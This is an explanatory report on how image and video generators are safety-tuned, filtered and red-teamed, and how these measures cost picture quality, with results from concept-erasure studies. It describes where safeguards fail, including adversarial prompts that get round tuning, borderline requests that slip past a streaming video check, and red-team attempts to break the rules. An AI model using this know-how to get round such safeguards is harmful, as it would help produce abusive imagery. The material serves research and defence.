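# Safety tuning and red-teaming in image and video generators: what they cost and what happens when they are thin

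## What are safety tuning and red-teaming for image and video generators?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written request, or prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen, the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion and Runway's video models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products alone.

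Image and video generators can produce material that hurts people, so companies add safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent this. One safeguard is safety tuning, further training that changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it no longer produces certain content. In red-teaming, staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a system produce content it should not, so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find.

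The gravest harm that safeguards target is sexual imagery of children. Safeguards also target non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Companies also try to stop gore, hateful propaganda, copies of protected characters, and deceptive fakes, such as a photograph of a politician at an event that never took place. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test prompts for image generators, sorts the risks into nine categories, which also include self-harm, illegal activity and invasions of privacy.

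Sexual images of children are off limits in any setting, but the limits for most of the other categories depend on context. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator added to ChatGPT that March. Under its rules, users could generally ask for violence in a fictional scene, hateful symbols in an educational setting and pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out. A safeguard therefore has to take into account a picture's purpose as well as its content, and it can mistakenly block acceptable pictures or allow harmful ones.

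### From a sentence to a picture

Most research on safeguards concerns diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. One of their two main parts, the text encoder, turns the request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, where requests with similar meanings are close together. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with the prompt "Three golden retrievers". "Three dogs" is closest to it, "Two golden retrievers" is a little further away, and a cat is much further away.

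The second part, the denoising network, makes the picture. During training, developers add random noise to images and teach the network to predict it. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the embedding to estimate what part is noise, and the system subtracts some of that estimate. After many steps, a picture of dogs is left. Because the embedding guides every step, distorting it distorts the picture. A video diffusion model works on many frames together, which keeps the dogs consistent from frame to frame.

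Other generators, called autoregressive, build an image much as a chatbot writes a sentence. They predict a sequence of small units called tokens, one at a time, based on the request and the tokens so far. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 use diffusion, while its 2025 generator in ChatGPT is autoregressive. In the ChatGPT generator, the language model itself interprets the request, so a tuning method that modifies a separate text encoder does not carry over directly.

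### Five places for a safeguard

Suppose one user asks for three golden retrievers on a beach, and another asks for a nude photograph of a named actress who hasn't consented. A company can intervene at five points.

Safety tuning can start before the model exists, by filtering the training data. Classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, flag images for the company to remove. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such filters for explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. A model trained on few nudes has little to draw on when asked for the picture of the actress. The pictures of the retrievers should be unaffected, unless the filter also removed many useful photographs.

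Once the model exists, the company can tune its weights. In the methods that Yousaf and colleagues study, the developer collects pairs of captions, one unsafe and one a harmless counterpart, and retrains the text encoder until the unsafe caption lands where the harmless one used to be. In symbols,

$$T_\theta(p_u) \to T_0(p_s),$$

where $T_0$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ the retrained one, $p_u$ the unsafe prompt and $p_s$ its safe counterpart. The denoising network stays exactly as it was. It simply receives the numbers for, say, a clothed portrait, and draws one. Meanwhile the training also penalises the encoder for moving harmless prompts, so the embedding for the retrievers should stay near its old position. Other methods change the denoising network instead. When the aim is to remove one concept, such as nudity, from a trained model, researchers call the tuning concept erasure.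 Its drawback, as *Pulling The REINS* (2026) points out, is that developers must list in advance every concept they want gone.

The other three safeguards act while the product is running. The first filters the request. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) distinguishes blacklists, which check the prompt for forbidden words, from trained classifiers, which work on a numerical representation of the prompt. A blacklist containing "nude" stops the request for the actress, but also a request for a nude shade of lipstick. Classifiers handle context better but do badly on kinds of harm missing from their training data. Some newer filters therefore use large multimodal models (models that handle both text and images), which can apply a carefully written policy without extra training. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that cleans up the prompt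 and lets generation go ahead instead of refusing the request.

If the request gets through, the system can still steer the picture while it forms. In Safe Latent Diffusion, a well-known method, the denoising network makes an extra prediction at each step for unwanted themes such as "nudity" or "violence", and the method pushes the image away from that prediction. This needs no retraining. The picture of the actress drifts towards something harmless, while the dogs, which are unrelated to the listed themes, should change little. *When Safety Collides* (2026) criticises methods that string all the harmful keywords together, because they do not account for how the categories interact. For video, *Pulling The REINS* reports that adjusting the noise is not enough, and its method changes the network's internal activations instead.

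The last safeguard is a classifier that checks the output. Stable Diffusion has a safety checker that masks images it flags as sexual or otherwise unsafe, so the second user would get a blank. Video is harder to check than a still image. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a test set for generators that animate a starting picture, includes a frame of hands beside a knife. With one prompt the hands chop vegetables, and with another they commit self-harm, so a check on the frame alone cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains for Runway that each frame of a finished clip may look fine while the clip as a whole does not.

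Runway is also preparing models that stream video to the user as they generate it, so checking the finished clip would be too late. Instead, the company sends frames to a classifier that takes under half a second on average, and cuts the stream if the classifier flags something. In the company's tests, the input check stopped the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material before the cut.

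Companies also add provenance labels, which record a file's origin in its metadata, and invisible watermarks in the image itself. These help others recognise a picture as AI-made, but they don't block any content.

### The safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.0

A system card is the safety document a company publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) shows how a large company combines several of these layers.

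Safety classifiers first check the request for the actress, and if they flag it, it never reaches the image model. Any request they miss is checked by a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. This monitor checks the text together with any picture the user has uploaded, and it can stop generation. If it allows generation, it checks the finished image before the user sees it. The request for the retrievers goes through the same checks and, if they work properly, passes unchanged.

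Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which can reason and search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to convert harmful requests into safe ones, so the second user may well get a different picture from the one requested. This is an example of safety tuning in a commercial product, and it leaves less for the filters to catch. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts written to break the rules, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts in either mode produced a harmful image that the safeguards would have let through.

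OpenAI kept the same basic safeguards for Images 2.5 and added a check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits. A bioweapons expert judged that some Images 2.0 outputs, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. Both cards say OpenAI now screens inputs and outputs for such content. Neither card lists steering during generation as a safeguard.

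### What red-teaming adds

Companies use red-teaming to look for unforeseen failures in their safeguards before the public finds them. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI first tested the model's raw capabilities internally and used the results to choose areas of focus. It then had vetted outside testers, some of them from the contractor Scale AI, try to get around the safeguards. It turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable automated test of the whole system. It also generated artificial conversations from its written policies to test each part of those policies more thoroughly than manual testing alone allowed.

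The automated test produced two scores. The "not_unsafe" score reflects how often the system avoids output that breaks the rules, and the "not_overrefuse" score reflects how often it avoids refusing requests that the rules allow. Both matter because a developer who tracks only the first can raise it by blocking more of everything.

Developers use red-teaming findings to improve the other safety layers. A harmful image that got past the output classifier can help train the next version. Repeated failures on one theme may call for more tuning or a clearer rule. Runway's manual testers concentrate on the borderline material that its input check is least likely to stop, because that is where the live stream is most vulnerable. Red-teaming itself doesn't change the model, so any downside for ordinary users comes from the fixes that follow.

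### Two different costs

Safeguards can make a generator less useful in two ways. One is quality loss, where the generator fulfils a harmless request with a worse or less accurate picture, such as one showing two retrievers when the user asked for three. The other is over-refusal, where the safeguards block a harmless request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*, which DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused but Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew.

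Where a safeguard sits in the system largely determines its side effects. A filter that only blocks requests or outputs can over-refuse, but it can't reduce image quality, because it leaves the model's weights alone and doesn't change the pictures it lets through. Data filtering, tuning and steering all change the pictures the model makes, so they put quality at risk. Tuning can also cause over-refusal when it teaches a chat model in front of the image generator to refuse too much. Rewriting prompts can exchange one side effect for another. When Cheng and colleagues tried it to reduce over-refusal, refusals fell, but the new prompt often no longer meant what the user had asked for.

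Some over-refusal is deliberate. At launch, OpenAI's 2025 generator did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children, and the company set its classifier to label doubtful cases as "child". In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic images of children. Of the images it gave that label, 20% were something else, and young-looking adults were a likely source of error. Few people would want OpenAI to reduce these errors by failing to detect more children.

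### How researchers measure safety and its costs

Over-refusal is fairly easy to count once researchers agree on which prompts are harmless, but that agreement is hard to reach. They send the harmless prompts and record the share that return an error, a refusal or a blacked-out image.

Quality takes more work, and studies of safety tuning have mostly relied on two coarse measures. FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, indicates how realistic a set of images is. A standard image-recognition network converts a set of real photographs and a set of generated images into lists of features, and FID measures the gap between the two sets:

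$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary within each set. A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so matching every generated image with the wrong prompt wouldn't change the FID.

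CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its prompt. A model called CLIP turns the image and the text into embeddings, and the score is the similarity between them, commonly multiplied by 100, so higher is better. The score reflects the general subject but can miss details. In an example from Yousaf and colleagues, the prompt specified a yellow beak. The safety-tuned model got the beak wrong, but its image scored higher than the original model's correct one.

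TIFA checks whether a picture matches the details of its prompt. It breaks the prompt into questions, which a second model answers by examining the picture. For a prompt about three blue vases, the questions might be whether there are vases, whether they are blue and how many there are. A picture with two blue vases would score 67%, because two of the three answers match the prompt. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, the untuned model scored 76.3% across the full set of prompts, so even a model with no safety tuning gets many details wrong. Any loss caused by a safeguard is therefore measured from 76.3%, not from 100%.

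Researchers usually report safety as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for forbidden content that produce it. The same untuned model averaged 67.6%, while the version that Yousaf and colleagues tuned with their own method averaged 1.2%. These rates depend heavily on how hard the test requests are, so figures from different test sets are not comparable. A generator that answered every prompt with a black square would score 0%, so the rate is of little use without a measure of how well the generator handles harmless prompts.

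## Why can safety tuning make a model worse at harmless pictures?

Safety tuning can make harmless pictures worse because it changes weights that the model also uses to draw them. In a diffusion model, the weights that help draw a nude also help draw faces, statues and people on beaches, so tuning the model to stop drawing nudes alters those pictures too. The damage varies greatly between methods, and much of it doesn't show up in the usual quality scores.

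### How developers tune a trained model

Some methods retrain only the text encoder. The developer writes the goals of the training as losses, which are numbers that the training drives down. DES, a method from 2025, follows the usual pattern. Its main safety loss is

$$L_u = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(u_i),\,t_i\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is one of $B$ unsafe prompts, $t_i$ is the safe embedding the developer chose as its target, and $T_\theta$ is the encoder being trained. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss reaches zero once every unsafe prompt's embedding points the same way as its target. Another term moves the embedding of "nudity" itself to a neutral position.

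The penalty for moving harmless prompts is a separate utility loss. It compares the retrained encoder with the frozen original, $T_0$, on harmless prompts $p_i$:

$$L_{\text{util}} = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big).$$

According to Yousaf and colleagues, most text-encoder methods share this second loss and differ mainly in where they send unsafe prompts. SafeCLIP sends them to safe captions written for the purpose, SafeR-CLIP to the nearest safe neighbours, and DES to a distant safe anchor. Adv-Unlearn trains the encoder on adversarial prompts, which are written to get round the tuning, and steers them towards something neutral.

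Concept erasure more often changes the denoising network. *VisualErase* (2026) describes early methods that weakened the network's response to a prompt or edited the layers that connect words to visual features. Later methods covered more associations and trained against adversarial prompts.

Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, give a clear example of an erasure objective, written for video. They keep a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and train a second copy as a student. The teacher processes the same half-finished clip twice, once with an unsafe prompt $c$ ("a nude person") and once with a safe one $c'$ ("a fully clothed person"). The student receives only the unsafe prompt, and the training pushes its internal activations towards the target

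$$H_* = H(c) + \alpha\, M \odot \big(H(c') - H(c)\big).$$

$H(c)$ and $H(c')$ are the teacher's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. $M$ is a mask with values near 1 where the nude body appears and near 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The target therefore moves from nude to clothed only inside the mask. A second loss, $L_{\text{preserve}}$, penalises changes outside the mask. The full objective is $L = L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss.

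Reinforcement learning works without a fixed target. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) generate several images for each prompt, score them, and adjust the denoising network to make the higher-scoring images more likely. A CLIP-style model scores each image by comparing it with the text. Using the original prompt for this comparison would reward nudity whenever the prompt asked for it, so the researchers alter the text first.

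They first average the embeddings of some safe descriptions and of some unsafe ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. This gives a safety direction, $v$. For an image embedding $z_I$ and a prompt embedding $z_T$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} z_I\cdot z_T & \text{if } z_T\cdot v \ge 0,\\[4pt] z_I\cdot \dfrac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert} & \text{if } z_T\cdot v<0. \end{cases}$$

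When a prompt asks for something harmless, such as three retrievers, the training rewards images that match the prompt. When a prompt asks for a nude, the highest reward goes to the image that matches a safer version of the description. The training then subtracts the average reward of the images made from the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. This scores each image only relative to others from the same prompt, so prompts with large swings in reward don't dominate the training.

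### Why removing one concept disturbs others

Suppose a model draws a horse from two learned features, a hoofed body and a mane, and a zebra from the same hoofed body plus stripes. Training that suppresses horses can weaken either of the horse's features. If it weakens the hoofed body, the model also gets worse at drawing zebras, unless the training includes a second loss to protect them. Real networks spread each concept over far more features, but they have the same problem, which researchers call entanglement.

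*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that training text-to-image models inevitably entangles concepts. One source is the text encoder, which often treats a prompt as a bag of words, without capturing how the words relate. The denoising network can also entangle concepts on its own. When the researchers erased "horse" with ESD, a widely used method that retrains the denoising network, donkeys and zebras were visibly degraded. The damage also grew with entanglement. STEREO, a method designed to withstand adversarial prompts, scored 31.96 for "castle", which overlaps little with other concepts, but only 1.81 for "dog", which overlaps a lot (lower scores mean more damage).

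*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept can both miss its target and damage a related concept. Erasing "car" left "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" affected "red bus". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) mapped visual artefacts and found them in pictures of similar concepts that nobody had meant to erase.

Erasing a concept from an image model mainly harms its pictures of related concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found this pattern, but "bell cote" (a small bell shelter on a roof) and "oboe" got worse whichever concept was erased. Before any erasure, the model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In *HOSE* (2026), erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, also made the model worse at drawing unrelated classes. A test on a few common objects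 could therefore miss some of the harm.

Trying to remove a concept completely can make a model much worse at harmless pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had a CLIPScore of 25.75 before tuning. SAeUron removed the target concepts in 100% of tests, but CLIPScore fell to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, removed them in 96.83% of tests and kept a score of 24.57. Because these are different methods, the gap in CLIPScore isn't simply a result of SAeUron's higher removal rate.

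In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect some trade-off. They distinguish erasure that makes the forbidden picture itself less likely from erasure that interferes with the guidance leading to it. If tuning only breaks the link between a word and a picture, another prompt may still produce the picture. Making the picture itself less likely should be more robust, but it means changing weights that other pictures may need. In their tests, methods that resisted adversarial prompts better tended to have more side effects.

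### The loss that standard scores miss

By 2025, DES had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 far safer while its images scored about as well as before on FID and CLIPScore, which suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Yousaf and colleagues suspected that these scores were too coarse. They surveyed twelve earlier safety methods, and the evidence that each one preserved image quality relied on FID, CLIPScore or both.

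They retested eight methods with TIFA, using 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The table shows the main results and those for SAGE, their own method. Attack success is an average over five sets of prompts meant to produce sexual images.

| Method | What it changes | Attack success (%, lower is safer) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 | nothing | 67.6 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
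| DES | text encoder | 1.0 | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| Adv-Unlearn | text encoder | 0.4 | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| SafeCLIP | text encoder | 38.1 | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| STEREO | denoising network | 2.5 | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| MACE | denoising network | 7.4 | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| RECE | denoising network | 18.1 | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | steering during generation | 59.8 | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
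| SAGE | text encoder | 1.2 | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its FID was slightly better than the untuned model's and its CLIPScore only a point lower, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. TIFA fell 13 points on questions about food, from 84.1% to 71.1%, but just over one point on questions about spatial relations. CLIPScore was almost the same for every category, so it didn't reveal that food had the largest drop.

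Some other methods did have worse coarse scores. Adv-Unlearn had a worse FID and a lower CLIPScore than the untuned model, but its accuracy on counting questions also fell from 63.6% to 44.5%, which can't be seen from either score. Someone who asks for three retrievers would notice a wrong count more than a small change in overall realism.

Making a model worse at harmless pictures doesn't reliably make it safer. SafeCLIP had the lowest TIFA score in the table and still produced sexual images in 38.1% of the tests. DES, a different method used on the same model, did better on every measure, so at least part of the quality loss must come from how the developers tuned the model.

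Two further tests suggest that the problem extends beyond TIFA. On GenEval, which checks simple compositions such as two named objects in one picture, the untuned model averaged 60.8%, DES 56.7% and MACE 36.2%. MACE produced both objects in only 8.8% of pictures, down from 34.9% for the untuned model. The other test used 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The untuned model scored 56.1 and DES 44.5, a much bigger gap than on TIFA. The sample is small, but the gap may be bigger because long prompts contain more details that a damaged encoder can lose.

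### How embeddings collapse

Yousaf and colleagues traced the loss to the geometry of the text encoder's embeddings. They first measured how widely a set of harmless prompts spreads out. If $z_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, scaled to length one, and $\bar z$ is the average embedding, the spread is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2, \qquad R_s=\frac{S_\theta}{S_0}.$$

$S_0$ is the spread under the original encoder, and $S_\theta$ is the spread after tuning. A ratio $R_s$ below 1 means the prompts have bunched together.

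A toy case with three prompts shows the effect. On a circle of radius one, "three blue vases" is at 0 degrees, "two blue vases" at 60 degrees and "two red vases" at 120 degrees. Each prompt differs from the next in one detail. The average of the three vectors has length 0.667, so their spread, which is $1-\lVert\bar z\rVert^2$ for vectors of length one, is 0.556.

If tuning squeezes the prompts to 0, 50 and 100 degrees, the average vector grows to length 0.762 and the spread falls to 0.420, so $R_s$ is 0.755. The distance between "three blue vases" and "two blue vases" shrinks from 1 to 0.845. The denoising network still responds to positions as it did before, so it gets a weaker signal about how many vases to draw.

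The utility loss barely reflects this squeeze because it measures how far each prompt has moved from its old position, not the distances between prompts. The first prompt hasn't moved, the second has moved by 10 degrees and the third by 20, so the average cosine with the old positions is 0.975 and the loss is only 0.025, even though the spread has shrunk by almost a quarter.

Real prompts that differ in a single word tend to be much less than 60 degrees apart. If two of them start 10 degrees apart, a shift of 20 degrees can carry one past the other's old position. The network may then draw two vases when the user asked for three. The picture would still look realistic and show vases, so FID and CLIPScore could stay good.

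Squeezing all the prompts evenly, as in the toy case, leaves each prompt with the same nearest neighbours. In practice tuning also reshuffles them. To measure this, the researchers listed the $K$ nearest neighbours of each prompt before tuning, $N_i^{(0)}$, and after it, $N_i^{(\theta)}$, and calculated the overlap

$$J_i=\frac{|N_i^{(0)}\cap N_i^{(\theta)}|}{|N_i^{(0)}\cup N_i^{(\theta)}|}.$$

If a prompt keeps four of its five neighbours, the two lists contain six different prompts between them, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. DES averaged 0.52, which means roughly a third of a typical prompt's neighbours had changed. In the researchers' illustration, a prompt about a cat moves close to "Three golden retrievers".

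DES lost more accuracy in the categories of TIFA questions where the spread ratio and neighbour overlap were lower. The size of the loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss. Adv-Unlearn kept less of the original spread than DES (72% against 80%) and scored lower on TIFA (63.1% against 71.6%). Their neighbour overlap was almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.52, so it can't explain why Adv-Unlearn did so much worse.

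These correlations come from one method and about a dozen categories, and they can't prove that collapse causes the errors. Collapse also can't explain all the errors, because MACE and STEREO lost 13.7 and 6.4 points on TIFA even though they change the denoising network and leave the text encoder alone. Entanglement inside the denoising network is the likelier explanation for those losses.

### Can developers avoid the loss?

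If collapse causes the errors, preventing it should bring the accuracy back. SAGE tests this by adding two losses to DES. The first penalises any fall in spread below the original level:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta).$$

In the toy case this loss would be 0.136, more than five times the utility loss for the same squeeze. The second penalises changes in how similar each prompt is to its 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder.

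With neither addition, the model scored 71.6% on TIFA. The spread loss alone raised this to 74.5%, the neighbour loss alone to 76.0%, and the two together to 75.4%, less than a point below the untuned model. Accuracy on food recovered to 83.5%. Because the researchers changed only these parts of the training, these results are much better evidence of a causal link than the correlations.

With both losses, attacks succeeded almost as rarely as they did against DES. A developer can therefore remove nearly all the sexual content that these tests elicit from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and keep nearly all the accuracy that TIFA measures, so much of the decline on harmless pictures that earlier studies found was avoidable.

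But preserving the original neighbourhoods can also preserve links between harmless prompts and nudity, so the researchers calculate the neighbour loss after shifting the embeddings in the direction of "nudity". Without that shift, average attack success in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and from 2.8% to 14.0% on the hardest set of prompts. CLIPScore improved by only 0.1.

SAGE also did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the TIFA score fell from 79.1% to 75.7% and attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time. A rival method, AlignGuard, kept about the same accuracy, but attacks on it succeeded 36.5% of the time. The remedy applies only to tuning that changes the text encoder and, like concept erasure, needs a list of unsafe concepts in advance.

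Kumar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning for safety training, and report that Stable Diffusion 1.4's overall GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Over the same training, the share of inappropriate images on a standard set of risky prompts fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. Their GenEval scores include two difficult tasks that Yousaf and colleagues left out, which lowers the average.

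Most of that improvement in composition probably came from the training data, which included more than 7,100 prompts similar to those in GenEval and so trained the model in the skills that the benchmark tests. A version trained only on nudity prompts is a fairer test of safety training by itself. It scored 44.12%, still a little above the untuned model, so safety training needn't damage composition.

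FID, however, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, which the researchers attribute to training on the model's own synthetic images. They interpret this as a change in the pictures' style rather than a sign that they look worse. That may be right, but FID measures departures from real photographs, and a higher GenEval score doesn't show that the pictures are still as realistic.

The design of the reward made a large difference. In a separate test, where even the untuned model had a high FID of 90.91, training that only penalised images for matching unsafe prompts, with no harmless prompts to practise on, raised FID to 167.49. Training with the steering reward and harmless prompts raised it only to 98.52 and produced a safer model. Another version cut detections of nude body parts to 15, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the untuned model, but it did worse on other harms, and 33.43%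 of its images were inappropriate overall.

### Steering newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is from 2022, and newer generators have different text encoders and denoising networks. The best evidence on these newer models comes from steering during generation, which isn't safety tuning but also has to redirect unsafe requests without affecting harmless ones. According to *TEA* (2026), training gives lasting erasure but takes a lot of compute and risks worse results on unrelated prompts, while training-free methods are easier to set up but remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

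In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety direction from a language model would work in an image generator. To find this direction, they took 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place, and averaged the differences between the language model's internal representations of the two prompts in each pair. Then they used 27,000 harmless texts to learn a mapping from the language model to the generator's text encoder. During generation, they added the translated direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the representation of every token in the prompt.

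The table shows results with Llama 3.1 as the language model. The "rotation" mapping preserves distances and angles as far as possible, while "regression" fits the harmless texts more flexibly. CLIP similarity here is on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Generator | Steering | Attack success (%) | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | none | 30.7 | 0.319 | 29.2 |
| | regression | 11.0 | 0.306 | 35.5 |
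| | rotation | 3.8 | 0.308 | 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | none | 28.6 | 0.309 | 34.5 |
| | regression | 12.4 | 0.297 | 42.4 |
| | rotation | 3.5 | 0.284 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | none | 38.4 | 0.332 | 31.5 |
| | regression | 17.1 | 0.319 | 33.9 |
| | rotation | 8.7 | 0.297 | 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | none | 30.4 | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| | regression | 10.5 | 0.287 | 42.2 |
| | rotation | 0.2 | 0.249 | 73.5 |

As the researchers increased $\alpha$, unsafe output fell and the match with harmless prompts generally got worse, but how much worse for a given gain in safety depended on the model. Flux1-Schnell became much safer with little loss. Z-Image-Turbo became almost perfectly safe on these prompts, but its FID more than doubled.

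Some of Z-Image-Turbo's apparent safety may come from damage to its images. Pushing the model in a random direction still cut attack success from 30.4% to 17.1%, and FID (higher is worse) rose to 45.8. An image too distorted to show anything clearly will also pass a nudity detector. On Flux1-Schnell, the random push made little difference to safety, so the gain there seems to come from the safety direction.

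Using a separate direction for each kind of harm improved the balance on Flux1-Schnell. But the best version used the test set's labels to choose which directions to apply, and a deployed product would have to choose them without those labels.

The good result for Flux1-Schnell should be read with care because Poppi and colleagues measured quality only with CLIP similarity and FID. Rotation lowered CLIP similarity by about 3%. DES lowered CLIPScore by only about 4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, despite a 13-point loss on food. The Flux figures therefore don't show whether the steered model still counts vases correctly.

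All these generators have open weights, so anyone can download and change them. Commercial systems are harder to study because outsiders can't compare a model before and after safety tuning. The collapse of a separate text encoder also may not occur in a product like ChatGPT's image generator. So although the experiments show how tuning can affect a model, they don't measure its effect on the leading products.

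### Video

There is less evidence for video, but it includes one of the starkest examples of hidden damage. Rudnik and colleagues adapted ESD to remove nudity from HunyuanVideo, an open video generator. They then tested the model on VBench, a benchmark of ordinary video prompts that scores visual quality separately from semantic accuracy, which covers whether the clip contains the right objects, actions and colours.

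ESD reduced the share of unsafe videos from 53.14% to 1.76% across four sets of nudity prompts. On the ordinary prompts, the videos remained smooth and sharp but very often showed the wrong thing. Visual quality fell only from 83.37 to 80.79, but semantic accuracy fell from 71.77 to 41.96. The model's score for showing the requested type of object dropped from 82 to 29, and its score for the requested human action dropped from 90 to 46.

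The researchers' own method kept semantic accuracy at 67.05 but left 19.54% of the videos on nudity prompts unsafe. They tested how the preservation loss affects this balance on one set of nudity prompts. Without the loss, 4% of videos were unsafe. The figure rose to 26% when they protected everything outside the masked region and to 44% when they protected the whole frame. In this test, more protection kept the surroundings closer to the original but left more videos unsafe.

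Methods that act during generation vary just as widely. SAFREE, which alters the text embedding and steers the clip as it forms, reduced semantic accuracy on HunyuanVideo to 45.06, almost as low as ESD did. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) reports a much milder effect for its method, SIRUS, on CogVideoX, another open generator. Visual quality fell from 0.834 to 0.818 with SIRUS and to 0.791 with a rival method, VideoEraser. SIRUS removed the target concept in 70.4% of videos, compared with 44.4% for VideoEraser.

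A small loss of quality means little if the unwanted concept still appears. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) reported up to 72% fewer unsafe videos with visual fidelity intact. When Chen and Feng tested that method on five concepts, including nudity, churches and garbage trucks, quality fell by 0.013, but the method removed the concept in only 27.6% of videos. They ran it on a different generator from the other methods, so the comparison is rough.

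Removing nudity can ruin a scene, and such a result shouldn't count as a success. Chen and Feng found that T2VUnlearning, which retrains the model, removed nudity in 88% of their test videos, compared with 80% for SIRUS, but it often did so by removing the person.

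## Does removing unsafe images from the training data cost quality?

Many users of image generators believe that removing nudes from the training data makes a model worse at drawing the human body. The belief comes mainly from two releases by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and 2024. Each release changed several things at once, so neither isolates the effect of removing nudes. A controlled experiment from 2026 found no loss of quality, but its filter removed few images and its quality scores are poor at detecting malformed bodies.

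### The complaints about Stable Diffusion

Before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used a detector to score each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Microsoft's copy of the model card gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. A cut-off that low also removes many images whose scores indicate they are probably harmless.

Users protested, including a moderator of one online community, quoted in The Decoder, who objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that users could add adult material themselves by further training. He also said that no critic had explained why a public model should include both adult content and pictures of children. The worry is that a model that has learned the two separately may combine them.

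Stability AI conceded part of the complaint within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made good pictures of people harder to get, but reports that buildings, wildlife and landscapes improved. For version 2.1, the company continued training with a looser filter (a cut-off of 0.98, according to the model card) and reported better anatomy and hands.

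This is the best evidence for the users' belief, but the looser filter still removed adult content, and the company said it mainly reduced false positives. If the stricter filter did harm anatomy, the loss of harmless pictures of people is a likelier cause than the loss of adult content, which users usually blame. Even that is uncertain, because version 2.1 also had more data and more training. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, and Fortune (2022) reported that changes in how the tool encoded data, not the adult-content filter, had made it harder to imitate named artists.

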